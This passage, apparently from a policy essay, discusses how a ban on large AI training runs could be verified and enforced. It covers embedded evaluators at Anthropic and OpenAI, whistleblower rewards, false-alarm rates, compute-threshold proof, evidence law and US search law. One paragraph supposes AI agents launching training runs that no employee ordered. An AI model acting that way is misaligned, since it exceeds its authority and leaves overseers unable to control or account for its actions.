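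Supervisors may also come to see things as the company does, or hope to work there one day, a problem called regulatory capture. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He found its staff too deferential to the banks. Common remedies are to move supervisors to another company every few years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and have a separate team compare how several companies handle the same problem.

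### The embedded evaluators of 2026

AI companies now have a voluntary version of this. In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators there would also get "employee-like access".

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

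METR, which joined in October, is more independent. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators who own shares in the company. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike banks, which cannot choose their regulators, Anthropic chose METR.

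OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and press accounts of both arrangements.

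| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff in advance |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
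| Right to explain the limits publicly | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms would make it hard for Apollo to learn from an informant. Evaluators contacted by employees outside the approved group have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those employees therefore couldn't report a secret project to the evaluators without the company knowing. OpenAI told NPR, whose story the station carried, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

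In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the four organisations but argues that the terms break Altman's promise. He quotes another of Apollo's conditions, under which it can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say publicly that it declined.

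Anthropic's terms are clearly better for detecting violations, but excluding model architecture would leave a serious gap under a research ban. The transformer was a new architecture, and the draft treaty's inspectors would be looking for discoveries like it.

The evaluators also have little time. Transluce's assignment lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team from METR and another nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. The team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though it considered their judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

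ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments of OpenAI's four outside evaluators, which concern how the company's models behave and whether its safeguards and tests would catch bad behaviour. None of the four is assigned to check that OpenAI kept to its pauses in training. However, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which at least puts outsiders close to the work that a ban would cover.

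Relations between staff and evaluators are already tense. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, a supervisor learns less in a company where employees think they could be fired for talking.

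### Paying for tips

Employees can also report directly to a regulator. The SEC has paid for tips about securities violations since Congress created a whistleblower programme in 2010. The informant has to provide original information voluntarily, and can stay anonymous by submitting it through a lawyer. If the information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the informant receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

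In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid $255 million to 47 people, according to its annual report. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips. Without them, there were about 230 tips for every award, though the comparison is rough because awards often come years after the tip. By September 2022, cases that used whistleblowers' information had led to orders for more than $6.3 billion in penalties and repayments.

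Those totals do not show whether the SEC would have found the same violations without help. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases that the companies' own managers did not reveal, employees uncovered 17%, journalists and industry-specific regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

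Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where informants could claim a share of what the government recovered, employees uncovered 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also found that 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

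The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for *Occupational Fraud 2024*, most of them thefts from employers. Tips exposed 43% of the cases and internal audits 14%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Both studies cover only frauds that somebody discovered, so a regulator can't use either to estimate what share of violations informants would catch.

Rewarding informants with a share of the fine may work badly for AI. SB 53 has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not reach the SEC's minimum for an award. If the SEC's percentages applied anyway, the informant would get at most $300,000. An employee with shares in a leading AI company might lose far more by speaking up. A verifier that wants tips from such employees would have to offer fixed rewards or set much higher fines.

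### Who can report, and to whom

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would apply the SEC's model to smuggled chips. The Commerce Department would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines it collects for export violations. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling disk drives to the Chinese company Huawei. Under the bill, an informant's share would have been $30 million to $90 million. The Senate has passed the bill, but it will lapse in January unless the House passes it too.

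Such rewards could lead investigators to undeclared chips, including ones bought for a secret training run. They would not cover reports of a forbidden experiment on legally purchased chips. An employee who reported such an experiment would have to rely on laws that offer protection but no reward.

| Rule | Who has protection | What they can report | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | None | In force since January 2026 |
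| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and people who help them | Violations of the AI Act | None | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, legal violations and serious dangers | None | Bill in Congress |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | People who report export violations | Illegal chip exports | 10–30% of fines | Senate has passed it |
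| Draft treaty | Anyone with credible information, and their families | Any violation of the treaty | Optional | Proposal |

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for safety, so it may not cover an engineer who notices an unexplained training run. The state's general whistleblower law covers other employees if they report something illegal, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

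The EU protects a wider group of informants, including contractors, which helps compute monitoring because contractors build and maintain many data centres. But the AI Act limits what they can report, because training a very large model is legal in Europe if the developer meets its duties. An informant would have to know that the company had failed to meet some of them.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors, and companies could not remove these rights by contract. This matters because OpenAI used to have departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, a practice it dropped in 2024 after it became public. In the second half of 2026, Fist and colleagues were still asking Congress to legislate whistleblower protections.

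Baker and colleagues would go further and give employees regular private meetings with the verifier. If everyone has to attend, the company cannot tell who used the meeting to report something. They would also let employees see what their employer has told the verifier, in confidence. An engineer might know that a cluster trained a model for three months but not that the company had declared it idle.

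### False accusations and frightened researchers

Some tips will be wrong. An informant may have a grudge, work for a competitor, or have seen only part of a lawful project. An inspection based on a wrong tip could disrupt a company's work and expose its secrets. A rule that rewards accusations should therefore punish deliberate lies and keep the suspect's name confidential until there is other evidence.

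An American programme against Chinese espionage shows how investigations can affect researchers. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated scientists who had allegedly concealed links with China. In 2021, it charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but dropped the case a year later. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

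A ban on AI research could have a similar effect, especially if its scope kept changing. Researchers might avoid lawful work on efficient medical models because an official could later classify it as restricted. They might also stop talking to foreign colleagues, and a verifier would then lose one of its best sources. The draft treaty's agency for answering questions would help only if it answered quickly and researchers could rely on its answers.

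### Informants in states that punish them

Whistleblowing is least dependable in secret government projects, where a treaty would need it most. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, described the country's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him from Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison.

A large workforce does not guarantee that somebody will talk. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. Western governments were suspicious, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. By the calculation above, a project with 10,000 members would have almost no chance of staying secret for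 a year.

The draft treaty would oblige states to offer informants and their families asylum, travel papers and safe transport. Scher and colleagues point to a 1949 American law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. They leave cash rewards optional because a government might see them as payment for betraying one's country.

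Asylum helps only people who can leave their country. Pasechnik defected during a business trip to France to buy laboratory equipment. A government that wanted to protect a secret AI project could refuse to let its researchers travel.

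## From an alert to proof of a violation

An alert from an informant or a sensor gives a verifier a reason to look at somebody more closely, but it may be wrong. How often alerts are wrong depends on both how rare violations are and how good the test is.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters, and the operators of five of them are breaking the rules. Its test has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, it will produce:

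5 × 0.95 ≈ 5 true alerts

995 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false alerts

Only about a third of alerts are therefore correct. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be about one false alert, and about 83% of alerts would be correct. Improving the detection rate instead would hardly help, because even if the test caught all five violators, two-thirds of its alerts would still be false.

| Violators among 1,000 clusters | Alerts that are right, with 1% false alarms | Alerts that are right, with 0.1% false alarms |
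|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 49% |
| 5 | 32% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 98% |

The regulator doesn't know how many violators there are, so it can't be sure which row applies. If the ban works and violations become rarer, each alert is less likely to indicate a real violation.

These figures assume that the regulator tests each cluster once. If it repeats the test every five minutes, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time and independent results, the chance that a lawful cluster sets off at least one alarm in a day is 1 − 0.99^288, or about 94%. After one day, the regulator would have flagged about 940 lawful clusters along with the five violators.

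The test that combines a whole day's power readings allows for this repetition. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality keeps the chance that a lawful site ever triggers it below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. This assumes that false alarms in different five-minute periods are independent. A real site might break that assumption by running the same odd background job for weeks, so Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier should calibrate the test on each site's own readings.

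A second kind of evidence can help. Suppose shipping records show unexplained chip purchases by 60% of violators but only 3% of lawful operators. If the regulator pursues only the clusters that fail both checks, it keeps about three of the five violators, misses the other two, and will usually have no lawful cluster left. About 91% of the remaining suspects are guilty.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways of detecting violations, from satellite images to reports sent by the chips. It finds none foolproof and recommends combining them. But a second check adds less evidence than it seems to if it can be wrong for the same reason as the first. For example, a lawful company that has just expanded might have both new chips and an unfamiliar pattern of power use, so checks on each could raise a false alarm.

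### What the regulator has to prove

Much of the technical research stops at detection, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge their own survey does. To punish someone, a regulator would normally have to prove three or four things.

| What it must prove | Evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| A run covered by the rule took place | Power readings, job logs, saved weights | The chips were doing something else |
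| The run exceeded the limit | Chip-hours, chip speed, size of the model and its training data | The estimate is wrong or includes work that doesn't count |
| This company or person did it | Contracts, payments, login records, testimony from staff | A customer, a subsidiary or an intruder did it |
| They knew (under some rules) | Messages, budgets, training plans, false log entries | It was a mistake |

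A power meter mainly helps prove that a run took place. It is poor evidence of the run's size and no evidence of who ordered it. An engineer who worked on the project may be able to explain who ordered the run and why, but may not know exactly how much compute it used.

Legislators can make the regulator's job easier by requiring less proof. Under the draft treaty, for example, finding undeclared chips is enough to prove a violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional violations, so the European Commission doesn't have to show that a developer knew it was breaking the rules if a careful one would have known.

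It may become harder to prove that a company knew about a violation as AI agents start more of the computing jobs. If an agent launches a training run that no employee ordered, the logs will show whose chips it used, but there may be no message or plan to show that anyone at the company knew about it.

### Estimates close to the threshold

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

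compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose investigators establish that 5,000 H100s worked on one model for 60 days. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, that comes to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP if utilisation was 35% and about 1.2 × 10^25 if it was 45%, and the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 lies between those figures. Investigators therefore need to know the utilisation, as well as the exact number of chips and running time, to tell whether the developer exceeded the threshold. They also need to know the number format, because it changes the chips' peak speed and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its format.

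The other method is the formula given earlier, six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists agreement between the two methods as a possible check on a declared figure. If the estimate from hardware is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the estimate from the formula is only 9 × 10^24, the difference may be undeclared training, or it may come from recalculating intermediate results to save memory, which the guidelines leave out of the total.

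The guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that actually used 1.04 × 10^25. Proving that such a developer broke the law on purpose would be very difficult.

This uncertainty matters less the further a run is above the limit. Suppose an investigator's estimate has a standard deviation of 20%, and its errors follow a bell curve. If the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance that the run exceeded 10^25 is about 80%. If it is 2 × 10^25, the chance is over 99%.

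One solution is to set the threshold for declaring training runs lower than the absolute limit, as the draft treaty does. A developer who secretly trains a model with about 10^24 FLOP may or may not have crossed the limit, but has certainly broken the duty to declare any run above 10^22 FLOP.

### What counts as one run

A developer might also argue that the regulator has added together training runs that should be counted separately. For example, the developer could train a model to just below the limit, stop, and continue a month later under another project name.

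The Commission's guidelines deal with this by counting a model's whole life, starting with its first large training run. Any later work to improve the model that its developer does, or pays someone else to do, is treated as part of the same model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. If the second company was working for the first, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If it was independent, it added only 22% and normally has no such duties. Investigators would therefore have to use ownership records and payments to establish who controls the second company.

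To apply the one-third rule, they also need to know how much compute the original model took, which its developer may never have published. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines provide substitute thresholds for companies that cannot find out. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model. It is easier to prove that someone crossed a fixed threshold like this one, but the threshold doesn't account for the size of the original model.

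Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on answers generated by a larger model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The guidelines count the compute used to generate the answers, unless the answers are public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model's total may therefore be far below the threshold.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could exploit this kind of reuse. It discusses "adjusted compute", the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. Adjusted compute is a better guide to what the model can do than the compute actually used, but it is much worse as evidence because the training from scratch never happened, and each side would hire experts to estimate how much compute it would have taken.

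Other boundaries depend on what the developer did with the results. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the guidelines count the compute for all 100. If the experiment fails and the developer throws all the answers away, none of the compute counts. Chip records look the same in both cases, so an investigator has to trace what happened to the answers. A company could also challenge the definitions, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

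### How much proof each step needs

The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. The table gives the usual American standards.

| Step | Usual standard | Would one alert be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Suspicion, or sometimes just a wish to check compliance | Yes |
| Inspecting without consent | Specific evidence, or a neutral plan for choosing sites | Possibly |
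| Imposing a civil fine | More likely than not | Probably not |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | No |

An alert that is right a third of the time is good enough to open an inquiry, because a false alarm mainly takes up some of the regulator's and the operator's time.

An alert that is right 83% of the time is not enough for a fine, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the regulator fined the operator of every cluster its test flagged, about one in six of those operators would be innocent.

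Legal philosophers discuss a similar case in which 1,000 people are watching a show and only 499 of them paid. Any particular spectator probably sneaked in, yet most people would object to fining one on that basis. An alert is better evidence because it comes from measurements of the accused operator's own cluster, but the 83% still depends partly on how many other operators are cheating. The regulator should look for the cause of the alert and let the operator explain it.

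The EU's AI Office, the Commission department that oversees developers of general-purpose models, can follow similar steps. It sends a formal request for information and can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent its first requests in August 2026, including requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

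Companies risk a fine if they give the regulator misleading answers, and a misleading answer can be easier to prove than the original violation. If a company says a cluster was idle in May but the cluster's electricity meter recorded heavy use that month, the regulator has evidence of a false answer even if it never finds out what the cluster was computing.

### Building a case from circumstances

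Market regulators often win insider-trading cases without a confession or a recording. In 2004, an American appeals court reinstated a jury's verdict that the radio executive Scott Ginsburg had passed confidential information to his brother and father. Nobody outside the family had heard the conversations. The SEC relied largely on phone records and trades that followed soon after the calls. It was a civil case, so the jury only had to find the SEC's account more likely than not.

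In 2009, the European Court of Justice ruled that if insiders trade while they have relevant confidential information, a regulator may presume that they used it. This makes it easier to prove that they used the information, though the accused can try to rebut the presumption.

An AI case could use the same reasoning. In the earlier example of a model too good for its developer's 100 declared chips, the unexplained chip-hours and the eight engineers' move to an unnamed project could each have an innocent explanation. The case becomes strong if the dates match and the company's explanations contradict each other, for example if the company credits the model to better methods but its own test results show no improvement in those methods.

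Evidence that somebody tried to hide the run would help prove knowledge. A developer who splits a job into pieces just under the limit, gives each piece a misleading name and deletes the shared plan will struggle to claim it was an accident.

But an investigator who searches thousands of companies will find some striking coincidences. One safeguard is to write down in advance what else should be true if the suspicion is correct, and then check it. For instance, if the eight engineers trained the model, their accounts should have opened its saved weights during those weeks.

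### Evidence that can survive a challenge

The regulator also has to show that its evidence is genuine. Courts expect a chain of custody, which is a record of who collected each item, who has held it since and what they did with it. Without one, the defence can suggest that somebody swapped a disk or edited a log.

An investigator can use hashes to show that a copied file is unchanged. Since 2017, American federal rules have let a qualified person certify a copy this way, so the regulator normally doesn't need a witness to authenticate it. For power readings, the court would also need proof that the meter was accurate and its seal unbroken.

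Giving the operator an identical copy of the evidence would protect both sides. Anti-doping officials similarly split an athlete's sample into two bottles so that a laboratory can check a disputed result against the second. A copy would matter even more between rival states, because each would suspect the other of planting evidence.

Evidence may have to be kept for many years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the Commission's five-year deadline for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Job logs kept for only five years could be deleted before such a case ends.

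New methods need an expert to explain them in court. US federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to present to a jury. They consider whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The facility power meter would do badly by these criteria today, because its error rates come from simulations and no standards exist for using it in court.

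DNA evidence had similar problems at first. In 1989, a New York judge refused to admit a DNA match between a murder victim and blood on the suspect's watch because the laboratory had not followed accepted methods. The suspect later pleaded guilty. The test had implicated the right man, but prosecutors could not use such results in court until laboratories agreed on how to do the test.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. It argues that studying the internal workings of AI models cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. For now, chip counts, electricity bills and saved weights are therefore more promising evidence than an interpretation of a model's weights.

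### Evidence that cannot be shown

Some of the best evidence may come from a spy, an intercepted call or a competitor's confidential files. Disclosing it could expose the source or reveal trade secrets, but the accused cannot easily answer evidence they have not seen.

Under an American law from 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace classified documents with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. If the judge decides the original is necessary and the government won't release it, the prosecution may fail. In some British civil cases, a lawyer with security clearance sees secret evidence on behalf of a party who isn't allowed to see it, but generally cannot discuss it with that party afterwards.

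The EU's draft rules treat business secrets similarly. According to Rijo, companies under investigation would get access to the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This would protect competitors, but advisers who can't show the documents to the company's engineers may miss an innocent explanation for an odd log entry.

A state that alleges a violation has to convince other states as well as courts. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim relied heavily on an Iraqi informant in Germany whom American intelligence officers had not been able to interview properly, and who later admitted lying. Other governments will remember this if the United States accuses someone of running a secret data centre and refuses to say how it knows.

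### Three inspections or seven

Scher and colleagues would let each country run its own verification effort alongside the draft treaty's technical body. No court would decide whether the United States or China had broken the treaty, so each government would have to decide how much doubt it could accept.

The nuclear powers faced this question in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

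Five of the 15 alerts in the worked example are true. If inspectors chose three alerts at random, they would have a 74% chance of finding at least one violator. With seven, they would have a 98% chance. But on average they would find only one of the five violators with three inspections and between two and three with seven, so most would escape in the first case and about half in the second.

A government has to judge whether 74% is enough, based on how much harm a missed violation would do, what else it gains from the treaty and how far it trusts its own intelligence services. Domestic politics matter too, since opponents of the treaty can always point to the remaining doubt and demand more inspections.

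The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by banning only training runs so large that they are hard to hide. Such a ban would be easier to verify, but it would leave smaller runs legal even as better methods let them produce more capable models.

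### What verification gives away

The Soviet Union also saw inspections as an opportunity for spying. Daley draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can also reveal the other's weaknesses, which the first side could use in a later war.

The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible from space, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who check it may learn a company's commercial secrets. A large AI cluster is as easy to spot as a silo, but it can serve customers, scientists and the armed forces at once. An inspector checking whether a run stayed under the limit could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites its military depends on.

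Limiting inspectors to summary figures reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. A rival could use a series of simple compliance reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially by comparing the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore warns that better monitoring can worsen the secrecy problem.

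Engineers' replies include several methods described earlier: hashes of data that stays with the operator, slow power meters and, perhaps one day, zero-knowledge proofs.

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international experts designed equipment that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors would not learn the details of a weapon's design. But the inspector has to trust that the light shows the true result, and the owner has to trust that the equipment isn't secretly recording.

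Daley calls for "filterability", the ability of the inspected side to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. In his view, no one has shown that this could work against a determined government. Under the draft treaty, staff who leak secrets could also face criminal penalties, but these would do little to deter an inspector who was spying for his own government, because that government would be responsible for prosecuting him.

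A red light is also weak proof, because a court or another government can't tell from it how large the run was or who ordered it. More detailed evidence would help, but collecting it from every site would expose the most secrets.

A verifier could limit the exposure of secrets by asking for details only after an alert. In the worked example, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would lead to closer inspection of about ten lawful clusters, while a 0.1% rate would lead to inspection of only one. Better sensors can therefore help protect secrets, although they can also reveal them. But this approach works only if operators cooperate after an alert. An operator with a lawful military project in the same building might refuse to let inspectors in, just as a violator would.

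## Legal limits on searching, recording and compelling disclosure

An operator who refuses to let inspectors in after an alert may be hiding a violation, or may only be using a legal right. In the United States, the most important rights to refuse come from the Constitution, so Congress can't remove them with an ordinary law. A treaty can't remove them either, as American courts have accepted since *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

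The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, and a judge may issue one only if there is a fair probability of finding that evidence in the place they want to search. Regulators often have more freedom, but how much depends on how they collect information.

### Entering a data centre

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a New York law that let police inspect junkyards without a warrant. Officers had visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn in 1982 and asked for his licence and his list of cars and parts. He had neither, and when they copied down serial numbers in the yard, they found that some of the vehicles were stolen. The Court reasoned that owners in a "closely regulated" trade expect inspections. Inspections without a warrant are allowed in such a trade only if the government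 has a substantial interest in regulating it and the inspections are necessary for the rules to work. The law must also warn owners to expect inspections and limit when, where and what the inspectors search.

An AI inspector who compared chips' serial numbers with a register would be doing much the same job. But AI may not count as a closely regulated trade. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court listed only four such trades that it had ever recognised: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard.

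*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* concerned a rule that hotels had to record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. Owners who refused could be jailed for six months. The Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records, by five votes to four, because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. Little, in *Opinion analysis*, reads the decision as narrowing the warrant exception for closely regulated trades.

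The government could argue that AI's dangers put it on the list of closely regulated industries, since the Court rejected hotels partly because they pose no comparable risk to the public. It could add that car junkyards were fairly new when the U.S. Supreme Court accepted them as a branch of the older second-hand trade. But data centres have no such heavily regulated predecessor. Three dissenting justices in *New York v. Burger* (1987) thought the Court had found close regulation in "the barest of administrative schemes", and there is still little American AI law. The argument would be stronger if Congress first passed a detailed licensing law. Even then, state inspectors might have less freedom than federal ones. New York's highest court rejected warrantless searches of this kind under the state's constitution in 1992, which could matter for enforcing the RAISE Act.

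A law would be safer from legal challenge if it gave operators a chance to object to demands for their records. The *Patel* ruling didn't affect the duty to keep records, and it allows an inspector to demand them with an administrative subpoena, a written order that requires no probable cause. A judge gets involved only if the operator objects. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand company records just to check that the company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is reasonably specific and relevant.

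The US Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business owner refuses to let them in. They can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as random selection. A regulator could therefore get warrants to inspect data centres at random without suspecting anyone.

These Fourth Amendment rules mostly add paperwork, and they need not give a guilty operator time to hide evidence. A judge can issue the warrant before the visit without telling the operator. If inspectors arrive with only a subpoena and reasonably suspect tampering, they can probably hold the records until a judge rules, as police can with a hotel's register, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*.

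### Records held by someone else

Cloud providers, banks and electricity companies already keep many of the records a verifier would want. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the law that makes banks keep copies of customers' cheques and report large cash transactions. Making a bank keep records is not a search, because the government does not see them until it asks. But two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting requirements could raise constitutional problems, since people's payments can reveal their activities and beliefs.

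Two years later, the Court decided *United States v. Miller*. Investigators had used subpoenas to get a suspected illegal distiller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks, and the Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in papers he had voluntarily given to a bank. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, would support most of the customer checks proposed for cloud providers.

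The Court later made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from a wireless company without a warrant, and the Court held that collecting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal a great deal about a person's private life, and that the customer had not really chosen to share them because it is hard to live without a phone.

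The U.S. Supreme Court extended this exception in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant ordering Google to search its location records for phones that had been within 150 metres of it around the time of the robbery. Google handed over anonymous data on 19 users. The police then asked for two hours of movements for nine of them and the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

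The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search, and that Chatrie had switched on the tracking himself. Six of the nine justices disagreed. Five of them signed the main opinion, which compares the location records to emails, photographs and documents that a user considers his own even though Google stores them. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful.

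A cloud provider's invoices and chip-hour totals look more like the deposit slips in *Miller*, because the provider creates them for its own business and they reveal little about anyone's private life. A customer's code, training data and weights look more like the documents in *Chatrie*. The sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, would instead ask whether the records are the person's own "papers" or "effects", which could also protect a developer's files on a rented server. A regulator could therefore probably collect totals routinely, but should expect to need a warrant, or at least a subpoena that the customer can challenge, to read the code. The Court said in *Morton Salt* that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals, so their objections would be weaker.

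Conversations with chatbots are harder to classify. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. That decision came before *Chatrie*, and another court could easily disagree. This uncertainty would affect the AI Futures Project's proposal to store the text of conversations for auditors.

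The Fourth Amendment also applies when a law makes cloud providers do the searching. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them, though it upheld the tests for safety reasons. A cloud provider legally required to read its customers' code would probably be acting for the government too.

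*Chatrie* also bears on the many monitoring proposals that give the verifier anonymous or summary data first and more detail only after an alert. Google released data to the police in similar stages. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the later stages of the Google search unlawful because the warrant set no criteria for choosing whose data the police could open next, and no judge reviewed their choices. The police had originally asked for the extra data on all 19 people, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. An AI law would be safer if it specified what kind of alert justifies each further demand, or required a judge's approval.

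### Watching from outside

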